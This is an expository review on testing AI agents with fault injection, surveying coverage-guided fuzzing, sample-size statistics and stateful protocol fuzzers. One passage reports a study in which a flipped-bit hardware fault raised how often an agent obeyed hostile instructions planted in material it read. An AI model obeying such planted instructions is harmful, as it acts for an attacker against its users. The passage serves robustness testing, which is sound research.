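# Coverage-guided fuzzing and lineage-driven fault injection as models for finding the faults that break AI agents

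## The problem of choosing which faults to inject

Fault injection tests software by deliberately making something go wrong around a program, such as cutting off a server or delaying a message, and checking whether the program still does its job. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication faults among AI agents, says the method is widely used because many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in live service. In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied fault injection to agents built on language models and faced an old problem with the method, which is that a system of any size has far more combinations of faults than anyone can test.

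### Agents, faults and failures

An agent here is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop. The model writes a call (look up this order, send this email), a surrounding program executes it and returns the result, and the model reads the result and chooses its next step. The recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results in one run is the agent's trajectory. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, define it as a single chain in which the model's text and the tool results alternate. They include the tool results because everything already in the chain influences what the model writes next. In the agents they studied, which never trimmed their history, a wrong value returned by the third call was still in the model's input at the thirtieth.

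A fault is a disturbance the tester introduces into the agent's surroundings, such as a timeout, an error message, or a stale or truncated result. A failure is a run that does not reach the required outcome, whatever the cause. Agents can fail without any fault, and they often succeed despite one. A tool server's breakdown is a failure of the server but a fault for the agent that called it. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) studies faults from the agent's standpoint. Its injector sits between the agent and its tools on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface for tool calls, and leaves the code on both sides unchanged. It can garble a few characters of a result, swap words in it, change its data type, replace it with an error, delay it, or withhold it entirely. Each tool call is thus a fault point, a place in the run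 where a fault can enter.

The outcome check, a rule fixed in advance, determines whether a run succeeded. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome using the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

### A refund with seven fault points

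Suppose an agent must refund a customer exactly once and tell the customer about it. This small task has the features that make agents awkward to test, including several fallbacks (other ways to reach the same goal if the first fails).

| Fault point | Tool call | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| O | Read the order from the orders service | M |
| M | Read the order from a receipt in the mailbox | O |
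| P | Read the policy document | none |
| R1 | Issue the refund | R2 |
| R2 | Issue the refund again after R1 has failed | none |
| E | Notify the customer by email | T |
| T | Notify the customer by a comment on the support ticket | E |

The outcome check uses the payment records and messages to confirm that the agent issued exactly one refund and that the customer received a notice. A check that only required a completed refund would pass an agent that had issued the refund twice.

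Retrying after an error at R1 risks paying twice, because the error can mean two things. The request may never have reached the payment system, in which case a retry is right, or the money may have moved and only the confirmation got lost, in which case a retry pays again. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, studied this ambiguity by replaying 96 recorded model responses against a small test system and interrupting the resulting actions at chosen moments. In 200 pairs of a crash followed by a replayed request, each of the three simpler set-ups repeated the action 117 times. The full set-up, which kept a durable record of actions and used a target able to recognise a repeated request, never repeated it. No live model took part, so the results apply to the software around an agent, not to an agent's judgement about when to retry. The simplest form of the refund example avoids the ambiguity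 because a fault there is an error returned before the call has had any effect.

Each fault point is either faulted or not in a given run, so *n* fault points give 2ⁿ possible fault sets, or combinations of faults injected together. Seven points give 128 sets, including the empty set, and twenty give over a million. In *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*, Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues (2016) estimate that exhaustively testing a single Netflix request, the one that starts the application, would take roughly 2¹⁰⁰ experiments.

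The 2ⁿ count is optimistic because it allows only one kind of fault. If each of the seven calls can suffer any of the six disturbances that Iannillo and colleagues built, the refund task has 7⁷ − 1 = 823,542 non-empty combinations, even without distinguishing faults that last for one call from faults that last for the whole run. Systems with fallbacks have a further problem of their own, because an undisturbed run may not include every call the system can make. For the refund agent, such a run might contain only O, P, R1 and E. A list of fault points drawn from that run alone would have four entries, giving 15 fault sets, and would omit the mailbox, the retry and the ticket comment.

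### Chance, hunches and rules

Testers who cannot try everything can pick at random, ask an expert, or follow a rule that uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next run.

Choosing faults at random requires no knowledge of the system and has a long record in industry, where the best-known example is Chaos Monkey, Netflix's tool for random and rather coarse disruptions. Most of the early work on agents also chooses faults at random. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) gives each tool call a set probability of a fault, and Iannillo and colleagues draw faults from a mix modelled on problem reports in 1,774 public MCP repositories. This approach is well suited to estimating how much a typical level of faults degrades an agent's performance, but it is a poor way to find a particular harmful combination. Suppose a tester of the refund agent decides before each run which of the seven points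 to fault, giving each a 20% chance. About a fifth of the runs will have no faults, and only about one in 76 will have faults at O and M alone, the combination that takes away both sources of the order.

Experts do better on such combinations because they know where the fallbacks are. According to Alvaro and Tymon's *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing*, an engineer watches the system succeed, talks to the teams that built its parts, forms a mental model of how it tolerates faults, and then chooses faults that would disable every fallback at once. But the model stays in one person's head, and somebody has to update it whenever the system changes. As far as Alvaro and Tymon knew, every bug credited to Jepsen, a well-known tool for testing databases under faults, had been found by the man who wrote it. Some tests of agents also use hand-picked faults. Mazumder and Lia (2026),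 in *AgentCheck*, record an agent's run and replay it with one of 12 types of fault in a tool's response. Across 120 scenarios, the best of five agents passed 105 and the weakest passed 77. A fixed list like this allows fair comparison between agents, but it can only include faults its makers thought of.

The remaining option is to choose faults by a rule. Every run produces a record, whether or not it ends in failure, and a rule can use that record to skip fault sets that earlier runs have made pointless to test. Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues used such a rule to cover their 2¹⁰⁰ scenarios in just under 200 experiments, and found 11 new critical failures.

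### How many runs one answer takes

Experiments on agents are more expensive than that comparison suggests, because one run of an agent is weak evidence of how well it performs. Bjarnason and colleagues ran a set of coding agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks, 60,000 runs in all, and the share of tasks an agent solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across its ten runs. Setting the temperature (which controls randomness in the model's choice of words) to zero did not remove the variation. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, but only 15.5% of them five times out of five. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) found that, on a single machine-learning task, results varied more between repeated runs of one agent with one model than between different pairings of agent and model. Comparisons based on three runs put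 the weaker pairing ahead 28 to 44% of the time.

So the outcome of an agent under given conditions is a success rate, the share of repeated runs that pass the outcome check, and a fault set does harm if it lowers that rate. Medical statisticians have long had a formula for the number of trials such a comparison needs. In the version that Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give for two proportions *p*₁ and *p*₂, with *p̄* for their average, each condition needs

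$$n=\frac{\left(z_{1-\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

runs. Here α is the risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and 1 − β, the power, is the chance of detecting a difference of the stated size. The customary choices are a two-sided α of 5% and a power of 80%, for which the two *z*-values are 1.960 and 0.842.

If the refund agent succeeds in 90% of undisturbed runs and in 60% of runs with a certain fault set, *p̄* is 0.75. The first term in the bracket is 1.960 × √0.375 = 1.200 and the second is 0.842 × √0.33 = 0.484. Their sum squared is 2.836, and dividing by 0.3² = 0.09 gives 31.5, so the comparison needs 32 runs with the faults and 32 without. MRC CBU's table *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test* gives 33 per group for the same case.

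The table also shows that smaller effects take many more runs to detect. Detecting a fall in the agent's success rate from 90% to 10% takes 7 runs per condition, while detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes 201. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, gives a lower figure of about 100 runs for a ten-point drop, at 90% power. Treating the undisturbed rate of 90% as known and testing only for a fall gives a number of about that size. Bhardwaj also reports that a sequential test, which stops as soon as there is enough evidence, cut the number of runs by 78%.

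Testing all 127 fault sets with 32 runs each, plus 32 undisturbed runs, would take 4,096 runs. Bhardwaj puts the cost of a complex run with a leading model at 5 to 15 dollars, so testing this one small task would cost between about 20,000 and 61,000 dollars. If none of the 127 sets had any effect, a 5% error rate would still wrongly flag about six of them. Choosing sets at random is no better, because it picks the O-and-M set about once in 76 runs, so collecting 32 runs of that set takes about 2,400 runs.

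Testers of agents also can't simply borrow the criteria of ordinary software testing. The Netflix team counted an experiment as a bug only if more than 75% of the affected requests failed. A fault set that lowers the refund agent's success rate from 90% to 60% does serious damage, but it wouldn't count as a bug under that criterion because only 40% of the runs fail.

*How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (Rubey, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of how many runs researchers can afford. The study injected faults into the model rather than its tools. For each faulted run, the researchers picked one of the model's numerical weights at random and flipped two of its bits, as a memory error might. They used 218 tasks, with 8 to 13 clean runs and 15 to 25 faulted runs per task, for a total of 6,814 runs. Even so, no single task had enough runs to reliably detect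 a fall from 90% to 60%. By the version of the formula for groups of unequal size, as in NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, each task would need about 25 clean and 48 faulted runs at the study's ratio. With 13 and 25, the chance of detecting such a fall is a little under one half, and with 8 and 15 it is below one third.

Rubey and colleagues mostly pool their tasks, which is reasonable for measuring the average effect of a random hardware fault. On a set of household-control tasks, for example, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.4%. They call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effect of faults from ordinary variation between runs.

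One of their results shows that an average over random faults can hide a harmful one. They measured how often an agent obeyed hostile instructions planted in the material it read, and the average rate hardly changed, from 32.7% without faults to 32.5% with them. They then took one fault that had led the agent to obey such instructions and ran the model with that fault on the whole benchmark. The rate rose from 31.0% to 43.0% overall, and from 57.0% to 92.0% in the part set in a workplace chat application, while the agent did its ordinary work as well as before. They had found that fault by chance. Testing each candidate fault takes dozens of runs, so a tester who wants to find similar faults deliberately has to be selective about which ones to try.

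Software testers have two well-developed rules for choosing what to test. Coverage-guided fuzzing keeps the tests that made a program do something new and alters them to make more. Lineage-driven fault injection, the rule behind the Netflix result, starts from a success and works backwards through the steps that produced it to find faults that would have prevented it. Both methods depend on the record a run leaves. Fuzzing needs a sign of new behavior that is quick to compute, but even without injected faults, two runs of the same agent diverge, often within the first few percent of their text. The lineage method needs to know which steps the success depended on, but a trajectory lists everything the agent read without marking what it used. The question is whether trajectories can still guide either method.

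## Coverage in software fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on many randomly generated inputs and watching for crashes. In the early 1990s, Barton Miller and colleagues wrote a tool called Fuzz to test the reliability of UNIX utilities. It needed no knowledge of the programs it ran. Some later tools analyse a program's code and solve for an input that reaches each part of it, which is systematic but slow. Greybox fuzzing lies between these two approaches. A greybox fuzzer repeatedly alters test inputs at random, guided by light measurements of what each run did. In coverage-guided fuzzing, these measurements record which parts of the code ran.

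The best-known fuzzer of this kind is AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), written by Michal Zalewski. *Technical Details*, an old AFL design document that the successor project AFL++ still publishes, describes the tool as a collection of hacks that had worked surprisingly well in practice, and most of the theory came later.

### The AFL loop

AFL starts from a few sample inputs, such as small image files if the program under test reads images. These are its first seeds, tests that it keeps for reuse. It holds them in a queue and runs a loop, which Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury (2017), in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, set out in roughly this form:

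```
queue = initial seeds
seen  = everything the initial seeds covered
repeat until time runs out:
    seed = next entry in queue
    repeat energy(seed) times:
        input = mutate(seed)
        run the program on input, recording coverage
        if the program crashed:
            save input as a crash
        else if coverage contains anything not in seen:
            add the new coverage to seen
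            add input to queue
```

AFL's mutations are crude. It flips bits, adds small numbers, writes in boundary values such as the largest integer, and deletes or inserts blocks of data, without predicting which code each change will reach. All the guidance comes from choosing which inputs to keep in the queue.

To measure coverage, AFL adds a few instructions to the program at every branch point. Each basic block, a stretch of code with no branches inside it, gets a random number. When a run enters a block, the added code combines that block's number with the previous block's number, uses the result as a position in a 64-kilobyte table, and adds one to the counter there. Each counter therefore stands for an edge, a jump from one particular block to another. Edges can distinguish runs that visit the same blocks in a different order. For example, a run through blocks A, B, C, D, E and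 a run through A, B, D, C, E share only the edge from A to B. Because the table is small, some edges share a counter (about 7% of them in a program with 10,000 branches), but checking the table takes only microseconds.

AFL also counts how often a run takes each edge and sorts the counts into eight buckets: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. A change from one loop iteration to two therefore counts as new, but a change from 47 to 48 does not. An input enters the queue if it reaches a new edge or a new bucket for an old edge. AFL discards an input that only takes known edges in a new order, because keeping such inputs would fill the queue with variations on the same path. For most programs, the queue ends up with between 1,000 and 10,000 entries.

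The design document reports an experiment on how much each part of the measurement contributes. The experiment fuzzed GNU patch, a program that applies edits to files, starting from a dummy text file that reached 163 edges.

| What the fuzzer kept | Edges reached |
|---|---|
| Nothing (blind mutation for a comparable number of cycles) | 265 |
| Inputs that reached new blocks | 1,130 |
| Inputs that reached new edges | 2,070 |
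| Inputs that reached new edges or new count buckets | 2,597 |

This was a single session on one program, but the gap between blind and guided fuzzing is nearly tenfold. There is much less evidence on bugs. In a companion experiment with simpler mutations, the full AFL method found one crash and the other three methods found none.

### Four nested conditions

Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury explain the gain with a program that reads a four-character word and crashes on exactly one:

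```
if s[0] == 'b':
    if s[1] == 'a':
        if s[2] == 'd':
            if s[3] == '!':
                crash
```

A fuzzer that guesses whole words at random, with 256 possible values for each character, needs 256⁴ guesses on average, or about 4.3 billion.

Suppose the fuzzer mutates a seed by picking one of the four positions at random and writing a random character there. Starting from `xxxx`, it produces `bxxx` with probability 1/4 × 1/256 = 1/1,024. That input doesn't crash the program, but it passes the first condition and so uses an edge that no earlier input used. The fuzzer keeps it and now only has to get one more character right.

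| Current seed | Next useful input | What is new about it | Mutations needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| `xxxx` | `bxxx` | Reaches the second condition | 1,024 |
| `bxxx` | `baxx` | Reaches the third condition | 1,024 |
| `baxx` | `badx` | Reaches the fourth condition | 1,024 |
| `badx` | `bad!` | Crashes | 1,024 |

The total is 4,096 runs, about a million times fewer than blind guessing needs. Blind guessing has to get all four steps right in the same run, so their small probabilities multiply. A fuzzer that keeps each partial success can get them right one at a time, so the total is the sum of four waiting times.

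Coverage can guide a search only when partial progress changes the measured coverage. The fuzzer needs fewer guesses here because the program checks one character at a time. If the program compared the whole word in a single step, `badx` would take the same branch as `xxxx`, the fuzzer would discard it, and the search would be back to 4.3 billion guesses.

### Energy and rare paths

The 4,096 figure also assumes that the fuzzer always works on the newest seed and moves on as soon as it succeeds. A fuzzer that rotated evenly through its queue, making one mutation per seed, would need about 10,240 runs, because it would keep mutating seeds that no longer lead to new coverage. A seed's energy is the number of new tests the fuzzer derives from it before moving on. AFL gives a seed about the same energy every time it comes up, often around 80,000 inputs. With a constant energy of 65,536, the four-character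 example takes 262,144 runs.

The waste is worse in real programs because most mutated inputs follow a few common paths. A program usually rejects a valid image file that the fuzzer has damaged, and almost always rejects a damaged file that was already invalid. Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury ran AFL for ten minutes on nm, a tool that lists the symbols in a compiled program. About 30% of the paths AFL found were taken by a single input each, while 10% were taken by between 1,000 and 100,000 inputs each.

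Their modified fuzzer, AFLFast, shifts energy towards the rare paths. One of its schedules sets the energy of the seed for path *i* to

$$p(i)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } f(i)>\mu\\[4pt]\min\left(\dfrac{\alpha(i)}{\beta}\,2^{s(i)},\;M\right) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here *f*(*i*) is the number of inputs so far that took path *i*, μ is the average of *f*(*i*) over all known paths, and *s*(*i*) is the number of times the fuzzer has already chosen this seed. α(*i*) is AFL's own energy value, β is a constant that keeps the first attempts small, and *M* is an upper limit. The rule skips a seed whose path is more common than average. Otherwise the seed gets a small batch of mutations at first, and the batch doubles with each later visit. In the four-character example, with α(*i*)/β set to 1, ten visits give 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 mutations, almost exactly the number needed to pass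 one condition. AFLFast's main schedule divides a seed's energy by *f*(*i*) instead of cutting it to zero. Other fuzzers give more energy to seeds that come close to one chosen place in the code.

AFLFast found nine previously unreported vulnerabilities in GNU binutils. It found six of them about seven times faster than AFL did, and AFL missed the other three in eight 24-hour runs. AFLFast is faster but, according to its paper, can't reach anything that AFL would not eventually reach, because both use the same mutations.

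### Estimating what remains unseen

A fuzzer that has found nothing new for an hour may have nothing left to find, or it may be about to find something. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) adapts a method from ecology to distinguish the two cases, since biologists also need to judge whether there are species they have not yet caught. It treats each input as a captured animal and each branch or path the input exercises as a species.

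The method, the Good–Turing estimator, puts the chance that the next input shows something new at

$$\hat U=\frac{f_1}{n},$$

where *n* is the number of inputs so far and *f*₁ is the number of species that exactly one input has shown. To see why, take any one of the *n* inputs and ask whether it would have been a discovery if it had come last. It would have been if it showed a species that none of the others showed, and the singletons are exactly those species. If 5 species have turned up once each in 1,000 inputs, the next input has about a 0.5% chance of showing a new one.

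In one of Böhme's campaigns, the estimated chance that the next input would discover a new species fell from 7 in a million after 12 hours to 0.8 in a million after 24. A tester can use such figures to decide when to stop. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if a campaign has exposed no error, the estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input will expose one. This holds only if an error would register as a new species. A bug that depends on an unusual value in code the fuzzer has already covered may not show up as a new branch.

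The estimate also assumes that every input comes from the same distribution, but a greybox fuzzer changes its distribution each time it adds a seed. According to *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025), AFL++ fits the species model because it picks seeds at random, unlike AFL, which takes them in turn. The study proposes testing related estimates of the total reachable code on 100 generated programs whose reachable code is known.

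### Four premises

Coverage guidance assumes that a new branch means new behaviour, that each run takes little time and compute, that the same input produces the same run, and that crashes are obvious. The last three assumptions mostly hold for ordinary programs.

AFL keeps runs fast by starting the program once and cloning the waiting process for each input. By default, it also aborts any run that takes more than about five times as long as normal. At 80,000 inputs a minute, the 4,096 runs of the four-character example take about three seconds. The same number of runs of the refund agent would cost at least 20,000 dollars.

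A fuzzer attributes any new coverage in a run to the input, which is reliable only if the same input follows the same path each time. AFL checks this by running each new seed several times. If the path varied between runs of the same input, as an agent's does, the queue would collect inputs that reached new code only by chance, and mutating one of them would no longer start the search from that code.

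Testers can detect a crash without knowing the program's correct output, because the operating system reports it. To catch errors that would otherwise go unnoticed, they compile the program with sanitizers, which add checks that stop it when, for example, it reads memory it shouldn't. The refund agent has no such built-in signal, so detecting its faults depends on its outcome check.

The remaining premise is that reaching a new branch reveals a new behaviour, or is at least useful. Coverage is necessary for finding bugs, because a test cannot expose a bug in code it never runs. Whether running more code means finding more bugs is an empirical question that researchers have argued over for more than a decade.

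### Does coverage predict bugs?

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) studied tests written by developers, not fuzzers. They made 31,000 test suites of 3 to 3,000 tests, each drawn at random from the tests of one of five large Java programs. They measured how well each suite detects bugs by using a tool to make thousands of small changes to the program and counting how many of the altered versions (mutants) the suite caught.

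Inozemtseva and Holmes found that test suites with higher coverage caught far more mutants. The rank correlation was between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 means the two measures put the suites in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. But larger suites cover more code and catch more mutants. When the researchers compared only suites with the same number of tests, the correlation for one program, Joda Time, fell from above 0.8 to about zero. For another, Apache POI, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size of the suites. Stricter kinds of coverage were no better than the share of lines run at predicting how many mutants a suite would catch. The researchers concluded that low coverage is a useful warning but that high coverage doesn't show that a suite is good.

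Six years later Holmes co-authored a paper that rejected this design. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) argue that developers add tests to exercise more of the program, rather than picking a fixed number at random. Size and coverage therefore rise together, they say, and holding one fixed necessarily weakens the apparent effect of the other. They point to an earlier study of 250 Java projects that compared the projects' existing test suites and found a strong correlation between coverage and mutants caught. Adding suite size did not improve the prediction.

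Chen and colleagues also show that the correlation can't always reach 1. If the outcome is whether a suite catches one particular bug, and 90% of suites catch it, even a perfect relationship gives a correlation of at most about 0.58. In their data, 23 of 6,068 available tests could detect one of the bugs, so a random tenth of the tests caught it 91% of the time. This is a serious problem for studies of single bugs, but less so for Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured the share of thousands of mutants that a suite caught. The argument about how people build suites is a stronger objection to their study.

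It carries over to fuzzing as well, since a fuzzer doesn't draw its tests from a hat either. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, looked at fuzzers directly. They ran 10 fuzzers on 24 C programs for 23 hours, 20 times each, which took about 13 years of processor time. The campaigns produced 341,595 bug reports. Automatic grouping reduced these to 409, and two engineers reduced those by hand to 235 distinct bugs. (A crash may be self-evident, but whether two crashes have the same cause is not.)

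Within a program, the average correlation between branches covered and bugs found was 0.91. Both counts can only grow during a campaign, so time confounds this correlation much as suite size did in the Java study. Coverage was a weaker guide to which fuzzer would find the most bugs. When Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman ranked the ten fuzzers on each program by coverage and then by bugs found, the two rankings agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.50. Even when two fuzzers differed clearly on both measures, the one that covered more code found fewer bugs, usually on 10 to 20% of the programs.

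Madadi, Lee and colleagues, including Böhme, later suspected that the bug counts were unreliable, rather than the coverage measurements, because bugs are much rarer than branches. In *In Bugs We Trust?* (2026), they split a set of test programs into two random halves, ranked the fuzzers separately on each half, and measured how well the rankings agreed, averaging over up to 10,000 splits. They did this for nine of the ten fuzzers in the 2022 data from Google's FuzzBench platform, and for new runs of eight fuzzers on Magma, a collection of programs to which researchers have added 138 known bugs.

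| Ranking on one half | Ranking on the other half | Agreement, FuzzBench | Agreement, Magma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs | Bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage | Bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, coverage rankings were better than bug rankings at predicting which fuzzers would find the most bugs in other programs. On Magma, where bugs are plentiful, the two did about equally well. With only one program in each half, FuzzBench's bug rankings agreed at 0.07, close to chance. The moderate agreement found in 2022 is therefore probably due more to the scarcity of bugs than to a defect in coverage.

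These results support using coverage to compare fuzzers over many programs, but they don't show that each new branch brings a fuzzer closer to a bug, and some evidence suggests otherwise. In the 2022 experiments, a fuzzer reached most of the branches it covered in 23 hours within the first 15 minutes, yet it kept finding bugs. An earlier study of random testing, which Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman cite, found more than half of its bugs in the last two thirds of the campaign, while branch coverage rose only from 90% to 94%. Many bugs are in code that tests have already run, but appear only when that code runs with particular values. It therefore makes sense to keep inputs that reach new branches, but a fuzzer that has stopped reaching them may still find bugs.

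### The cost of the next bug

Progress slows down in the same way whichever measure a tester uses. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four years of processor time on almost 300 open-source programs. They used AFL and libFuzzer. The latter is a Google fuzzer that calls a chosen function inside the program directly and keeps inputs that cover a new combination of branch and count. To estimate what extra machines would achieve, they rescaled the time in their recorded campaigns, treating eight hours on one machine as one hour on eight. This favours the fuzzers, because it assumes that parallel machines lose no time to coordination.

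Adding machines makes finding the same bugs much faster. On a set of 25 programs with one known vulnerability each, 512 machines would find in under a minute what one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. But finding each additional bug in the same time required multiplying the number of machines, often by about two. The number of machines needed to cover new branches grew in the same way or faster.

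The species model gives a reason. If an input has probability *pᵢ* of showing species *i*, the expected number of species after *n* inputs is

$$S(n)=\sum_i\left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right].$$

A species is likely to have appeared once *n* is well above 1/*pᵢ*. If the remaining bugs have probabilities of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 2,000, 1 in 4,000 and so on, each doubling of *n* makes roughly one more of them likely to be found. The formula describes a fuzzer that doesn't use earlier runs to choose new inputs. Coverage guidance makes later discoveries easier, but the recordings came from two coverage-guided fuzzers, so guidance evidently doesn't remove the exponential growth in the number of runs needed.

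### Fuzzers in 2025 and 2026

The original AFL has fallen behind other fuzzers in recent comparisons. *FrameShift* (2025) presents a method for changing the length of an input without breaking its format, and tests it by comparing seven fuzzer configurations on 16 programs, with ten runs of 48 hours each. Fuzzers with the new method covered the most code on 10 of the 16 programs, both when they started from nothing and when they started from good samples. Among the standard fuzzers, AFL++ did relatively better from nothing, and LibAFL, a newer toolkit, did relatively better from good samples. AFL and two research fuzzers together came first on only three programs across both conditions.

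*Semantic-Aware Fuzzing* (2025) also found AFL++ ahead in tests meant to provide a baseline for mutations proposed by a language model. AFL++ had the best branch coverage, including ties, on 18 programs after one hour, compared with 12 for AFL and 10 for libFuzzer. After four hours, the counts were 17, 10 and 14. This evidence is weaker because each fuzzer had three short runs, and Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman found that rankings after one hour differ substantially from those after 23 hours.

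Madadi and colleagues' runs on Magma support the same conclusion. AFL++ was consistently among the top four of the eight fuzzers by coverage, together with MOPT (an AFL variant that learns which mutations are most effective), Google's Honggfuzz, and SymCC, which solves for inputs instead of only mutating them. AFL and AFLFast were in the bottom four. Rankings by bugs found showed a similar split.

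## State in the fuzzing of network protocols

The fuzzers described so far give a program one input, usually a file, and start the next run afresh. A network server exchanges a series of messages with a client, and its response to each message depends on the earlier ones. For example, a server for FTP, an old file-transfer protocol, rejects a request to create a directory until the client has logged in. An agent's run is similar, with tool calls and results in place of requests and responses, so fuzzers for servers may offer an idea of state that is usable for agents.

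### What code coverage misses

*Stateful Greybox Fuzzing* (Ba, Böhme and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the web server H2O. Under the HTTP/2 protocol, a client must send a header frame before a data frame. When the header arrives, H2O sets a variable to show that it now expects data. It checks this variable before processing any data, and processes the data only if the header came first.

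Suppose the fuzzer's first attempt sends the two frames in the wrong order. H2O rejects the data, but the handlers for both frame types have now run. A later attempt with the right order can run the same code without reaching the part that processes the data. Edge coverage doesn't distinguish the two attempts, because a loop calls both handlers and no edge leads directly from one to the other. The fuzzer therefore discards the later attempt, even though a small mutation would reach new code.

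### AFLNet step by step

Pham, Böhme and Roychoudhury (2020), in *AFLNET*, extended AFL to deal with such programs. Their fuzzer plays the client and works as follows:

1. It takes recorded traffic between a real client and the server and cuts it into messages. Each seed is a sequence of messages.
2. It sends the messages one at a time and reads the status code in each response. It treats each code as a state and each step from one code to the next as a transition, and so builds up a graph of the server's states.
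3. It picks a state to work on, favouring states that few mutated sequences have reached and states that led to new coverage when it picked them before. It then picks a seed that reaches that state.
4. It splits the seed into a prefix that leads to the state, a middle that the server handles in that state, and a suffix. It mutates only the middle, either by changing bytes, as AFL does, or by replacing, inserting, duplicating or deleting whole messages.
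5. It sends the whole sequence, including the old suffix, because the effect of a mutation may only show in later responses. It keeps the sequence if it produced a new state, transition or branch.

For example, AFLNet might pick state 331 (user name accepted, password needed) in LightFTP, a small FTP server:

| Part | Recorded message | Response | Mutated message | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
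| Prefix | `USER foo` | 331 | `USER foo` | 331 |
| Middle | `PASS foo` | 230, logged in | `PASS bar` | 530, not logged in |
| Suffix | `MKD demo` | 257, directory created | `MKD demo` | 530, not logged in |
| Suffix | `QUIT` | 221, goodbye | `QUIT` | 221, goodbye |

Code 530 is new, so the sequence becomes a seed.

AFLNet found a critical vulnerability in Live555, a video-streaming server, after an average of 1 hour and 38 minutes. Two other fuzzers did not find it in 24 hours. AFLNet had happened to send a message that took the server straight from its initial state to playing, a transition that isn't in the protocol's specification. The transition was harmless in itself, but AFLNet kept the message sequence and mutated it until a very long second message exposed the bug.

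On LightFTP, AFLNet covered 121% more branches than a version of AFL that simply sends its inputs over the network. That version lacks both AFLNet's division of input into messages and its state graph, so the comparison can't show which of them helped. In *AFLNet Five Years Later*, Meng, Pham and colleagues (2024) separated the two by switching state feedback on and off in ten 24-hour runs on each of 12 servers. Adding state feedback to code feedback increased the number of state transitions covered by an average factor of more than 35, but raised branch coverage by only 0.01%. Two servers account for nearly all of that factor, and the median increase in transitions was about 80%. On one of the two, OpenSSH, the number of transitions rose from 94 to 30,481 while branch coverage fell by 1.1%. On LightFTP, state feedback lowered branch coverage by 2.4%, so the 121% gain reported in 2020 probably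 came from handling the input as separate messages.

State feedback was more useful when code feedback was switched off. It then led to significantly more branch coverage than blind fuzzing on 6 of the 12 servers and did no harm on the others. This setting is closer to agent testing, where the tester has no branch count for the model's decisions. There is less support for preferring rare states. Meng and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which this preference gave about the same code coverage as picking states at random or in turn.

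### Memory and variables as state

A poor definition of state may partly explain this weak result. Natella (2021) points out in *StateAFL* that a status code describes the outcome of the last request, which may be a poor guide to how the server will treat the next one. A web server returns code 200 after both a successful read and a successful write, but the write may have changed how the server behaves later.

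StateAFL identifies states from the server's memory instead. After each exchange, it copies the areas of memory that last for the whole session and computes a hash, a short number derived from their contents. An ordinary hash would change completely if a single memory address differed, so StateAFL uses one that gives similar values for similar contents and treats close values as the same state. It runs each seed four times and sets the tolerance so that 90% of the differences between repeated runs fall within it.

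On LightFTP, StateAFL found an average of 11 states, compared with 23 for AFLNet. It found fewer states than AFLNet on 8 of 13 servers and more on the other 5. Its code coverage was comparable to AFLNet's, and it did not need a hand-written parser for each protocol's responses. It also found a bug in the FTP server ProFTPD that AFLNet missed, though Natella attributes this to the extra strain that StateAFL put on the server's memory allocation.

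Ba and colleagues take the state from the program's source code. They found that the 50 most widely used open-source protocol implementations all keep their state in variables with named values, such as INIT or READY. Their fuzzer, SGFuzz, records every value assigned to these variables in a tree, where each path from the root is one sequence of values. An input that adds a node to the tree becomes a seed. In the H2O example, the right and wrong orders of frames follow different paths, so SGFuzz keeps both.

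SGFuzz is built on libFuzzer. In 20 runs of 23 hours on each of eight programs, it covered about 34 times as many state sequences as libFuzzer but only 2.2% more branches. It reached libFuzzer's final branch coverage about twice as fast. It also found 12 new bugs, 10 of which depended on earlier messages. One appears in Live555 when a client starts playing a file, stops and starts again, because the server doesn't properly reset a count of bytes from the first playback.

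SGFuzz covered 2.5% fewer branches than libFuzzer on one program, the media library GStreamer. GStreamer has a variable that records its confidence in a file's type as a number from 1 to 100, and SGFuzz focused on new sequences of these numbers. When Ba and colleagues excluded that variable, SGFuzz reached about the same coverage in 12 hours as libFuzzer did in 23.

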